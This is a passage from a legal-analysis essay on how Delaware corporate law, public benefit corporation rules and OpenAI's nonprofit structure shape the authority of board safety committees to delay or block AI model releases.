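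The law on conflicted transactions fits a release decision more closely, because the committee approves or refuses something that has not happened yet. When a controlling stockholder is on both sides of a deal, Delaware courts traditionally require the defendants to prove that the process and the price were fair. *Kahn v. M & F Worldwide* (2014) allowed the business judgment rule to apply instead if the deal had two protections. These are a committee of independent directors that negotiates and approves the deal, and a separate vote in which most of the shares not held by the controller support it, as the Delaware Court of Chancery summarizes them in *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation*.

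*Kahn* also required the controller to accept both conditions from the start. The committee had to be free to choose its own advisers and have the power to reject the deal for good. If the committee can only negotiate, the controller can wait for it to finish and then take the deal to the full board.

A committee's approval could lose its protective effect if even one member was not independent. In 2020, IAC, the controlling stockholder of the dating company Match Group, separated the two businesses. One member of Match's three-person committee had previously been IAC's chief financial officer. The Court of Chancery ruled that an independent majority was enough. *In re Match Group, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Seitz, 2024) reversed that part of the ruling and held that every member had to be independent.

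The legislature relaxed these rules in March 2025, in amendments that Klehr's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) connects to *Match*. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, most deals with a controlling stockholder now need approval from only an independent committee or a majority of the other stockholders. A deal that takes the company private still needs both. The amended section 144 counts the votes of the committee's disinterested directors, so one conflicted member no longer necessarily defeats the protection. The committee still needs express power to reject the deal.

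The amendments also make directors of listed companies harder to challenge. If the board has determined that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, and the director is not a party to the deal, the law presumes the director is disinterested. If a controlling stockholder is involved, the board must also find the director independent of that stockholder. A challenger can rebut the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. The presumption might have given the Stanford professors an initial advantage in a dispute over a deal, but it would not have changed the company's burden under *Zapata*. It does not apply to directors of a private AI company.

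In *Rutledge v. Clearway*, decided on 27 February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the SB 21 amendments. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* reports that the justices rejected the challengers' arguments that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken power from the Court of Chancery and wiped out existing claims. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) explains that a qualifying deal is now safe from damages and from equitable remedies such as an injunction.

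Another Oracle case involved both kinds of committee. Oracle bought the software company NetSuite in 2016, and stockholders claimed that Ellison, who had large stakes in both companies, had made Oracle overpay. Oracle's litigation committee tried to settle the suit, then returned it to the plaintiffs. The directors still in the case won at trial because the separate committee that negotiated the purchase had acted free of Ellison's influence. The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation* affirmed that judgment in 2025, finding that Ellison had not exercised actual control over Oracle or the deal.

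### What carries over to a release decision

The committees that won deference had full authority over the question, members without disabling ties, the power to hire their own advisers, and a record that a judge could check. A committee that is weak on one of these points can lose even if it is strong on the others. Oracle's litigation committee in 2003 had complete authority, respected lawyers and a very long report, but lost because of its members' ties.

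Most safety committees would probably have the most trouble getting independent advisers. If everyone who can test the model reports to the chief executive, the committee depends on management for its evidence, however independent its members are. It needs money and access to the model to bring in outside testers. A written record is easier to produce, but it should disclose the members' ties as well as the test results, since the omissions in the Oracle report further weakened that committee's already weak position.

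These features add less legal weight to a safety committee's decisions than to those of the other committees, because courts do not routinely review decisions to release a product. The table shows how the starting point differs.

| Decision under challenge | Who must persuade the court | What the judge examines |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary business decision, such as a product release | The challenger | Whether the directors were loyal, informed and in good faith |
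| A refusal to sue after a stockholder's demand | The challenger | Independence, good faith and the investigation |
| A Delaware litigation committee's motion to end a suit | The company | The same three points, the grounds for the conclusion and, if the judge chooses, the outcome |

A release belongs in the first row, for decisions without a conflict of interest, even if the chief executive is very eager to ship. The business judgment rule already protects the directors in that case, and an independent committee's approval adds only evidence that they took care. A stockholder also cannot make a court apply the *Zapata* test merely because the board overruled a safety committee.

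The position changes if the people who want the release would gain something that other stockholders would not. If a controlling stockholder has negotiated exclusive rights to the new model, for example, a court could treat the agreement as a conflicted transaction, and an independent committee with power to reject it would be valuable. But the court would defer to the committee for protecting the company from a bad bargain, and section 144 does not require the committee to consider the public's safety.

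A safety committee might be allowed closer ties than a litigation committee. Strine thought it easier to refuse a friend or a boss something he wants to do than to have the company sue him. That seems right, although he noted that the parties had cited no empirical research on such questions. A vote to delay a flagship model could cost colleagues a lot of money, and the chief executive may have recruited the members who must cast it.

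### Three members with ties

Suppose all three members of the safety committee in the running example have ties to the company. One owns a large block of its shares, another runs one of its customers, and the third also sits on a subsidiary's board. The chief executive will receive a $50 million bonus if the model ships this year, which gives a court a reason to look more closely. The committee approves the release, and a stockholder sues.

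A committee member who owns company stock is probably independent under corporate law. A higher share price benefits every stockholder, and section 144 does not count benefits that stockholders share generally. Her claim to independence would be weaker if a launch triggered a private sale in which only she and a few insiders could sell their shares. This is awkward for a safety committee, because many people want its members to resist the profit motive. A company that wants members without a financial interest in launches has to write that requirement into the committee's mandate.

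A member who runs one of the company's customers can be independent, depending on how much money passes between the two companies. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, a director who works for another company is not independent if its annual payments to or from the listed company exceed $1 million or 2% of the other company's revenue, whichever is greater. For a customer with revenue of $500 million, the limit is $10 million, so payments of $12 million would fail the test and payments of $2 million would pass.

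A Delaware judge would look beyond the exchange's rule and ask whether the customer could easily switch to another developer and whether the chief executive could punish it by raising prices or withholding access. A customer whose main product runs on the model might be unable to risk a quarrel, even if it pays only $2 million. A member from such a customer may also want the new model as soon as possible, which would give him a personal stake in the release.

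Both of these members have ties that give them reasons to favor a launch, which would cast doubt on an approval but make a refusal more convincing. The reverse would be true of a customer that had built a competing model, because it would have a reason to oppose the launch.

**The member on the subsidiary's board** has no divided loyalty if the company owns the whole subsidiary, because Delaware law expects its directors to run it for the parent's benefit. If the subsidiary has outside investors, she owes loyalty to them as well. The Delaware Supreme Court refused in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) to relax that duty for people who sit on both boards. A subsidiary that sells the new model to hospitals, for example, might need the launch more than the parent does. (OpenAI's overlapping boards raise a different version of this question, because a nonprofit controls the company.)

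She could step aside from the vote, but under the default rules for a three-member committee, the other two members would then both have to agree. If the customer's chief executive also had to withdraw, the committee could not act until the board appointed a replacement, and the directors who wanted the launch would help choose that person.

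## Does public benefit status let directors put safety ahead of profit?

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can usually give up profit for safety if they believe the company will eventually benefit. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) don't need that belief, because the law lets them weigh other people's interests as ends in themselves. After weighing those interests, however, they can still decide to release a model.

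### What an ordinary board may give up

The limits for an ordinary company come from *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craigslist published most classified ads for free and charged for only a few kinds. Two of its directors, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, controlled it. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, and later began to compete with it. In 2008 the two directors adopted a poison pill that kept eBay from selling its whole stake as one block. They said they were protecting Craigslist's public-service culture from what eBay might do after their deaths.

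Chancellor Chandler believed that the two men sincerely did not want Craigslist to maximize profit, but he held that this did not justify the pill. Directors may promote other people's interests, but doing so "must lead at some point to value for stockholders". He found that they had really adopted the pill to punish eBay, and he rescinded it. He did not order Craigslist to charge for more of its listings, which eBay had not requested.

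The directors in *eBay* had to show that their poison pill was reasonable because Delaware courts look closely at takeover defenses. Courts review decisions about product releases under the more lenient business judgment rule. Chandler wrote that under this rule a court will not question a rational judgment that charity, higher wages or a particular culture will eventually benefit stockholders. A board that delays a model can argue that a serious accident would bring lawsuits, drive away customers and invite regulation.

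Suppose a three-month delay would cost the company in the running example $300 million and cut the chance of a serious accident from 5% to 1%. If the accident would cost the company $10 billion, the delay saves it an expected $400 million, which is more than the delay costs. If the accident would cost the company only $5 billion but cost everyone else $100 billion, the company's expected saving falls to $200 million. The delay would leave stockholders an expected $100 million worse off but spare other people an expected loss of $4 billion.

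An ordinary board that recorded the second set of figures and delayed purely for the public's sake would be open to the objection that defeated Craigslist's directors. Few boards will have such exact figures, though, and directors can honestly add benefits that are hard to measure, such as customers' trust. The defense fails mainly when directors admit that they expect no benefit for stockholders, have a personal reason for the delay, or use safety to justify a takeover defense they cannot show to be reasonable.

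### Harm to everyone else

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, tried to make directors responsible for the harm their company does to the wider economy. He argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so directors who serve "stockholders" must avoid profits that cost those investors more through their other holdings. He alleged that Meta had put user engagement ahead of safety, and noted that its board cited $5 billion of safety spending when the company had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

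In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in the company they direct, not as owners of a diversified portfolio. If McRitchie had won, an AI developer's stockholder who also owned bank shares could have sued its directors over a model that damaged the banks. Laster also cited a warning from law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock that a duty to diversified investors might encourage competing companies to produce less and charge more, since the same people own them all.

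In the ruling, Laster wrote that directors "can and should" consider harm to society when it affects the company's long-term value, because a company that becomes a pariah will not prosper for long. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) agrees with the result but objects that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on a board's freedom to reduce such harm voluntarily. The passage on pariahs answers much of that objection, though it doesn't help a board that expects the harm to have no effect on the company's long-term value.

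Laster preferred regulation for that kind of harm because companies that disliked strict rules in Delaware's corporate law could incorporate in another state. He also noted that a company can change its directors' duties through its certificate of incorporation. For instance, it could limit its purpose to businesses that do not profit at the economy's expense, and a plaintiff could then ask a court to declare a forbidden act void. A certificate that barred the release of untested models might therefore bind a board more tightly than PBC status, which only requires directors to balance competing interests.

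### When the company is for sale

An ordinary board loses most of its freedom once it decides to sell control of the company. In *Revlon* (1986), the directors ended an auction in favor of a private equity firm, partly because the firm promised to support the value of Revlon's notes. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this breached their duty of loyalty. Once the directors had decided on a sale, their job was to get the best price for stockholders, and they could no longer argue that looking after noteholders would help the company in the long run.

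Suppose one bidder offers $50 billion in cash for an AI developer and plans to abolish its safety committee, while another offers $45 billion and promises to keep it. If both bids are equally likely to close, the board of an ordinary corporation that has decided to sell must accept the higher one. The directors cannot justify the lower bid by pointing to the company's long-term value, because the stockholders will no longer own the company.

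### What the PBC statute changes

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (sections 361 to 368) sets out the rules for PBCs. Under section 361, ordinary corporate law applies unless these sections provide otherwise, so a PBC's board can give a safety committee power and take it back just as any other board can.

Section 362 requires the certificate to name at least one specific public benefit. The definition includes a "reduction of negative effects" on people or communities, so preventing accidents qualifies. Anthropic's stated benefit, for example, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. A company could instead choose a benefit unrelated to safety, such as support for the arts.

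Under section 365(a), directors must balance three things:

- the stockholders' financial interests
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the public benefit named in the certificate

The statute gives none of the three priority, but a company can set its own, as OpenAI did when it required its directors to consider only the mission on safety questions. In the example with the $100 million net loss, a PBC's board could record the figures honestly and delay the model because of the $4 billion benefit to other people. It could probably also record the same figures and release the model, because the statute doesn't set how much public harm outweighs a given profit.

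Section 365(b) protects both choices. A court will treat directors as having met their fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if their balancing decision was informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The chief executive with the $50 million launch bonus would struggle to qualify as disinterested. Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict, unless it would be one in an ordinary corporation.

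Under the same subsection, directors owe no duty to a person just because that person has an interest in the stated benefit or is materially affected by what the company does. The public therefore has no claim based on the company's mission. If a model disrupts a hospital, the hospital might sue the developer under other laws, such as product liability law, but it cannot sue the directors for balancing its interests badly.

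A stockholder who proves that the directors failed to balance the required interests may still recover nothing from them. If the directors had no conflict of interest, section 365(c) does not treat that failure as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of an exculpation clause, so the clause can shield them from damages. The certificate of incorporation can reverse this rule. A company could do this to show it was serious about its mission, though its directors might then ask for better insurance.

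Section 366 requires the company to give its stockholders a statement every two years on its public benefit and on the interests of the people it affects. The statement must cover the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met its objectives. The board chooses the standards, and the company doesn't have to publish the statement or have anyone check it. The certificate or bylaws can require annual reports, publication, and an outside standard or certification. Adding these requirements would be an easy way to strengthen a safety committee, because the company would have to report regularly on test results that management might prefer not to disclose.

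Section 368 leaves the law for ordinary corporations as it was. This blocks most of an argument that an investor in an ordinary company might make, that founders who could have chosen PBC status but didn't must have wanted their directors to care only about profit.

### The first court ruling

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, but no court gave direct guidance on it until July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco. By then, Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* had counted nearly two dozen that had listed their shares or planned to.

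The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In January 2025 it urgently needed cash to comply with its debt terms. Two funds that already held 25.5% of its common stock and almost $109 million of its debt offered $20 million, on terms that let them convert the debt into shares, after which they would own nearly 85% of the company. The conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in a 2021 financing round. A committee of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and bankers, then approved the deal without the stockholder vote that holders of more than half the stock had requested.

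In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.*, Cook (2026) dismissed a suit by stockholders who together held nearly 30% of the company. He held that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have no duty to get the best price when they sell control, because a duty to pursue only price would conflict with their duty to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests. Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote that such directors "can and must balance". An AI developer with PBC status could therefore accept the $45 billion bid and keep its safety committee.

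Cook left open whether courts should still examine such a sale more closely than an ordinary decision, because section 365(b) protected the committee either way. He suggested that if they do, they might ask whether the directors' balancing was reasonable. The stockholders conceded that the committee's members were independent, and complained only that it had not looked hard enough for a better deal, which concerned one of the three interests the directors had to balance. Cook compared the test of "ordinary, sound judgment" to the law on corporate waste, under which a decision is waste only if the company got essentially nothing for what it gave up. Few decisions to release a model would fail that test, since a release normally brings in revenue.

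The stockholders argued too late that the committee had done no balancing. They had not alleged this in their complaint or used section 220 to inspect the company's records. Cook therefore did not examine whether the committee had considered MPower's students, and the directors won without having to show that it had. This first ruling on public benefit corporations protected a board from its investors, but it is not evidence that a court will make a board take its mission seriously.

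Section 365(b) may also protect outsiders who deal with the board. Cook dismissed the claim that the two funds had helped the directors breach their duties, because the section treats the directors as having met those duties. An exculpation clause would not protect outsiders in this way, since it removes only the directors' own liability for damages. The same reasoning could protect a business partner that pressed a PBC's board for an early launch.

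### Who can sue over the balance

Only stockholders can bring a claim that directors failed to balance the required interests. Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own, together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

The table assumes that all of a company's shares have the same value.

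| Value of the company | Holding needed if private | Holding needed if listed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $100 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $10 billion | $200 million | $2 million |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $2 million |

Plaintiffs would need $2 million of shares to sue a listed company worth $1 trillion, which is 0.0002% of the total. At $500 a share, that is 4,000 shares out of two billion. If the same company were private, they would need 40 million shares, worth $20 billion. That is 10,000 times as much, so in effect only its largest investors could sue.

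A safety charity could meet the threshold by buying $2 million of shares in a listed developer. It would still have to overcome section 365(b). In a derivative suit, it would also have to satisfy the demand rule and have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so it could not buy shares after a reckless launch and sue on the company's behalf over that launch. Larger shareholders have the resources to sue, but most bought their shares to make money and may be glad that the board chose profit.

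Section 367 applies only to suits that enforce the balancing duty, so a stockholder with a single share can still bring an oversight claim if the directors ignored a red flag. For most stockholders, an oversight claim is probably more promising when a board has disregarded its safety committee, especially if the release broke the law.

### How a company gives up the status

A PBC can become an ordinary corporation by amending its certificate or by merging into one. The statute once made both harder by requiring the approval of two-thirds of the voting stock. In 2017, section 363 still had the heading "Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights", according to Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017). The Delaware General Assembly's original act also gave appraisal rights to stockholders who objected when their company became a PBC, so they could have a court set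 a fair price for their shares.

The legislature removed the special vote in 2020, and section 363 now restricts only mergers that involve nonprofits. By default, dropping the status now requires a board proposal and approval by a majority of the voting stock, as with most other amendments. The directors must still balance the three interests when they propose the change, but section 365(b) probably protects that decision too. A company that wants the status to last can require a larger vote or a class veto in its certificate.

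### What a safety committee gains

PBC status does not create a safety committee or give an existing one a vote. If the nine directors in the running example release the model over their committee's objection, the committee has no more power to stop them than it would in an ordinary company.

Public benefit status does give a safety committee a better argument. The committee can tell the directors that a release would endanger other people as well as harm the business, and that they have a legal duty to weigh the danger to others. The directors also have a reason to want the committee's report, because section 365(b) protects only informed decisions. After the MPower ruling, Akerman advised boards to record in the minutes how they balanced all three interests. A board can record little about that balancing if it knows nothing about the people its model might harm.

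Supporters of public benefit status can reply that it matters even if nobody sues. Executives can no longer tell a safety committee that investors would take them to court for waiting, and directors who must consider the public at every meeting may come to see doing so as part of their job. In an article that Cook cites, Strine presented the statute as making it easier for directors to "do the right thing".

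The first part of this reply is right, but the gain is small because the business judgment rule already made the threatened lawsuit weak in most cases. The larger gain is that a PBC's board can honestly record that it delayed a model for the public's sake, whereas an ordinary board has to find a business reason for the delay. It is harder to say whether the status changes how directors think, and no court ruling can settle that question. Stockholders can normally still replace the directors, so a board that repeatedly sacrifices profit may not last long.

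## What power does nonprofit control give OpenAI's safety committee?

OpenAI's for-profit company has agreed not to act on safety matters without approval from the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the charity that controls the company. The committee can also stop the release of a model. But the charity's board can change the committee's mandate, and nine of its eleven members also sit on the for-profit board. If those nine want a release, the only outsiders with a clear right to object are the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

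### How the charity kept control

The charity is the OpenAI Foundation, which began in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation. It controls OpenAI Group PBC ("the PBC"), the public benefit corporation that develops and sells the models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left the nonprofit with a large stake but no control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that the plan would breach the directors' duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries and pose "a palpable and identifiable threat" to the nonprofit's purpose.

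OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general. It said so little about the replacement that Not For Private Gain (2025) had to assess it using Delaware's default rules. Under those rules, the PBC's directors would only have had to balance the mission against other interests.

The details came that October. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit made a series of commitments and Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta promised that "safety will be prioritized". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, accepted much the same terms. (Her financial adviser was Moelis & Company, the bank at the center of the *Moelis* litigation.)

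### What a charity's directors owe

OpenAI writes in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, presents this alongside similar promises from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce OpenAI's promise. A charity has no owners, so its directors owe their duties to the corporation and its charitable purpose. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court applied ordinary corporate standards to the directors of a charitable corporation, but added a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets.

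With a few exceptions, the law leaves enforcement against charities to the state attorney general, so that not everyone who dislikes a charity's decision can take it to court. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative of OpenAI's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". California's attorney general also supervises charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

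The attorneys general have no similar role in enforcing a PBC's duties, so they influence OpenAI's business mainly through the nonprofit. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), they can intervene if the Foundation's directors fail to remove PBC directors who undermine the mission, or if the safety committee lets a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. They would have had much less say over the committee if OpenAI had moved it to the PBC's board.

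An attorney general can also choose to do nothing. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) suspect that the two attorneys general may lack the will, the means or the political influence to hold OpenAI to its mission.

### What the Foundation owes other investors

A controlling stockholder has duties to the company's other stockholders, and the main recent authority on those duties is *In re Sears Hometown* (2024). Edward Lampert controlled a retail company whose independent directors planned to liquidate one of its two businesses. He thought the liquidation would destroy value, so he used his votes to rewrite the bylaws and remove two directors.

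Laster held that a controller who uses votes to change the status quo may not harm the company or its other stockholders knowingly or through gross negligence. Because Lampert had interfered with the board's plan, he also had to show that he had acted in good faith, after a reasonable inquiry, and by reasonable means. He showed this, but lost on the fairness of a later buyout. A controller who only votes against a change has much more freedom.

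The Foundation counts as a controller because it chooses the PBC's directors, even though it owned only 26% of the equity after the restructuring. If it removed directors for ignoring the safety committee, other investors could invoke *Sears Hometown*. Fried and Reiter note that a controller can also owe duties when it uses a blocking right.

They doubt that these duties would restrain the committee much. On safety questions, the PBC's certificate of incorporation makes the mission the only interest its directors may consider, so an investor would have to argue that the committee harmed the company by pursuing the company's own stated goal. The Foundation would not have this protection if it replaced directors for a reason unrelated to safety, such as securing larger payments for its grant programs.

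### Five sources of power

The committee's power rests on several documents, and OpenAI has published only some of them.

| Source of power | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What OpenAI has not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's place on the Foundation's board | The Foundation's board, within the limits of the memorandum | The attorneys general | The written consent of September 2024 |
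| The right to approve the PBC's actions | The Foundation and the PBC together | The Foundation | The contract |
| The power to halt a release | The Foundation's board, after notice to California | The Foundation and the attorneys general | The detailed terms, if any |
| The PBC directors' duty to consider only the mission | The PBC, with the Foundation's written approval | The Foundation and perhaps other stockholders | How OpenAI defines "safety and security" |
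| The Class N shares, which control the PBC's board | The Foundation, after notice to California for most changes | The Foundation | Further terms on its approval rights |

The attorneys general can also press the Foundation to use the rights that only it can enforce.

### A mandate that the Foundation can change

The committee's mandate comes from a written consent that the nonprofit's directors adopted unanimously on 15 September 2024. By default, a majority of the Foundation's board could narrow that mandate at any time, so the committee's main protection is the memorandum.

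That protection depends on how a court would read two sentences. The first says the committee "has and will continue to have" its power to order safeguards, including halting a release. The second requires the Foundation to give California's attorney general advance notice of "any material changes" to the committee's authority. OpenAI could argue that the second sentence would be pointless if the board could never reduce that authority. The attorney general could answer that the notice requirement covers changes that leave the power to halt releases intact. The attorney general's reading seems better, because the promise that the committee will "continue to have" its power would mean little if the board could abolish that power just by giving notice.

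Both sides agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would resolve disputes, which weakens a possible defense based on the reach of Bonta's authority or on whether California or Delaware law applies. OpenAI (2025) had left those arguments aside in a May 2025 letter to him. The memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it, but it sets no penalties, and the PBC is not itself a party. The natural target for a court order would be the Foundation, which would then have to use its powers over the company.

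The memorandum sets few rules for who sits on the committee, and requires only the chair to stay off the PBC's board. The chair, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all PBC board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The other three members in September 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, who all now sit on both boards. D'Angelo also runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain.

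### An approval right in an unpublished contract

A committee of the Foundation has no automatic authority over the PBC, which is a separate company. The memorandum therefore requires the Foundation and the PBC to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, section 122(18) should allow such a contract if it meets the section's other conditions.

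The contract's strength is hard to judge. The right must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release "along with the full board". If the contract keeps that arrangement, the committee may need most of the Foundation's directors to agree before it can block a launch. The committee can probably act alone, because the memorandum has separate wording on halting releases and the Delaware Department of Justice calls the committee "a critical decision maker", but the contract itself would have to confirm this.

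If the PBC released a model without the committee's approval, the Foundation would normally have to sue, because a committee is not a legal person. Nine of the eleven directors who would vote on the lawsuit also sit on the PBC's board. The committee could act without them only if its mandate lets it hire lawyers and sue in the Foundation's name. Its decisions reach roughly the fifth degree of authority against the PBC's board, since an outside body can enforce them. Against the Foundation's own board, they may be closer to the third degree, with the attorneys general as an added obstacle.

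The committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's "risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it, including when the model passes every test in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to Not For Private Gain, as of September 2026 OpenAI had not updated the framework to reflect this power.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop work on a model before its release. Its oversight covers "development and deployment", and a pause in training could count as a mitigation measure, but the memorandum's only example is halting a release. The question matters because a model can do damage while the company is still testing it.

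### Can a certificate replace the balancing duty?

OpenAI's certificate replaces the PBC statute's three-way balancing duty for "safety and security issues". According to Fried and Reiter, directors deciding these issues "must solely consider the Mission" and may not weigh the stockholders' finances or any other interest. The clause also protects directors and officers from liability for complying with this duty or helping others comply. An executive who obeys the committee's order to hold back a model therefore has strong protection against investors' claims.

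No court appears to have decided whether a certificate can do this. One argument against the clause is that the statute says directors "shall" balance all three interests. Under section 361, the PBC rules prevail over ordinary corporate law when the two conflict, so they could override the general freedom to limit a board's powers in the certificate. Section 365(c) lets a certificate change the rule on directors' liability for failures of balancing, but the legislature included no similar permission to change the balancing duty itself, which suggests that it meant the duty to be mandatory.

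OpenAI's drafters anticipated some of this by opening the clause with a recital that the company has already "considered the appropriate balance" of the three interests. On this view, the company struck the balance in advance for one class of decisions. The memorandum bases the clause on section 141(a), which lets a certificate reassign a board's powers. Laster reasoned in *Dollens* that a certificate limiting a board's powers also modifies its duties, which supports the same conclusion. The statute also sets no minimum weight for profit.

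The mission-only clause will probably survive if directors use it to justify caution. Even if a court struck it down, section 365(b) would protect an informed and disinterested decision to put public safety first. A ruling against the clause would do more harm after a reckless launch. If the clause were valid, directors who released a dangerous model for the money would have breached their duty to consider only the mission, but without it they could say that they had balanced all three interests.

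The law is unsettled on which stockholders have standing to enforce the clause. Section 367 allows stockholders to sue over the balancing duty only if they hold a minimum stake. A small investor could argue that a duty to consider only the mission is not a balancing duty, so the minimum does not apply. The Foundation owns far more than the minimum, but it would have to decide to sue a board made up of its own directors.

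Even if the clause is valid, it does not require directors to choose the safest option. It stops them from trading safety for profit, but they can still trade it for other public benefits. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and a director could sincerely believe that a faster release would do that by, for example, speeding up medical research. The certificate mentions safe development only among the things that the company "may" support. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety because their mission does not explicitly mention it.

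### The power to replace the PBC's directors

The Foundation's Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a power to remove them. The Foundation's board can therefore replace PBC directors who defy the safety committee.

According to Fried and Reiter, shareholders other than the Foundation can also remove up to a third of the PBC's directors in any twelve months, which would be three of the current nine. This requires two-thirds of the votes the Foundation doesn't hold. When OpenAI completed the restructuring, Microsoft owned 27% of the company and other investors and employees owned 47%. If votes follow ownership, those investors and employees could not have reached two-thirds without Microsoft, though later share sales may have changed that.

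*Not For Private Gain* warns that investors could use this power against directors they consider too committed to the mission. Fried and Reiter think it has little effect, since the Foundation can immediately appoint a replacement. Their argument is stronger as long as the Foundation is willing to keep appointing people whom investors dislike.

The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a material reduction in its Class N rights. The notice gives the attorney general time to sue but no veto. The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares altogether, and the Foundation would then lose its guaranteed control over who runs the PBC.

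Dismissing the chief executive takes an extra step: two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors must agree, according to trial evidence reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). The current board has eight such directors, so six would have to agree. If the PBC's board protected a chief executive who ignored the safety committee, the Foundation could keep replacing directors until it had six votes. That would be awkward because the directors it removed would also sit on the Foundation's own board.

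### How the committee has used its power

Most of the public evidence comes from testimony Kolter gave in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions its requests for more data before a final review had delayed a model. He also said the committee had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but lacked details of when and why the committee had used these powers.

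The testimony is good evidence that the committee has influence but weaker evidence that its authority is binding, because a company that agrees to a request has not tested whether it could refuse. The committee's legal power will become clearer only if the PBC's leaders want to release a model and the committee says no.

A security incident during tests of unreleased models in the summer of 2026 raised questions about what the committee had known beforehand and whether it had the resources to supervise such work. California's attorney general has since sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the incident. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and nuisance statutes, which apply well beyond charities. The state could therefore win an order against OpenAI without proving that committee members had breached their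 duties.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models from human feedback, joined the Foundation's board to serve on the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither the industry in general nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His appointment adds a member who can challenge technical claims and who owes no duties to the PBC as a director, but it gives the committee no new legal power.

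In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed appealed to the committee and two other bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts as they had before. They also denied being the source of a leak to the press.

The committee may have had little power to help them. It oversees "safety and security processes and practices", which could include the way employees report dangers, but nothing in the memorandum lets it reinstate anyone. It still has a strong interest in the complaint, because if employees stop reporting problems, it may not learn of a danger in time to use its veto.

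### Overlapping boards and missing staff

When OpenAI restructured, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony partly answers this criticism, since his committee did delay models. But the boards still overlap. The memorandum gave the Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who sits only on its own board. Christiano's appointment met that requirement about six weeks early, which the *OpenAI Report Card* called "the bare minimum".

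OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and to advance its mission and commercial success together. This defense has some merit, since directors who attend the PBC's meetings know the business better than outsiders would. On safety questions they may consider only the mission on either board, so they formally have no conflict between their two roles when they decide on a dangerous model. In practice, however, the same people approve the company's plans at the PBC and then judge at the Foundation whether those plans are safe, which makes it hard for them to check their own decisions.

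Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors in September 2026 as having commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. Under the memorandum, the PBC's board decides which of its own directors are independent.

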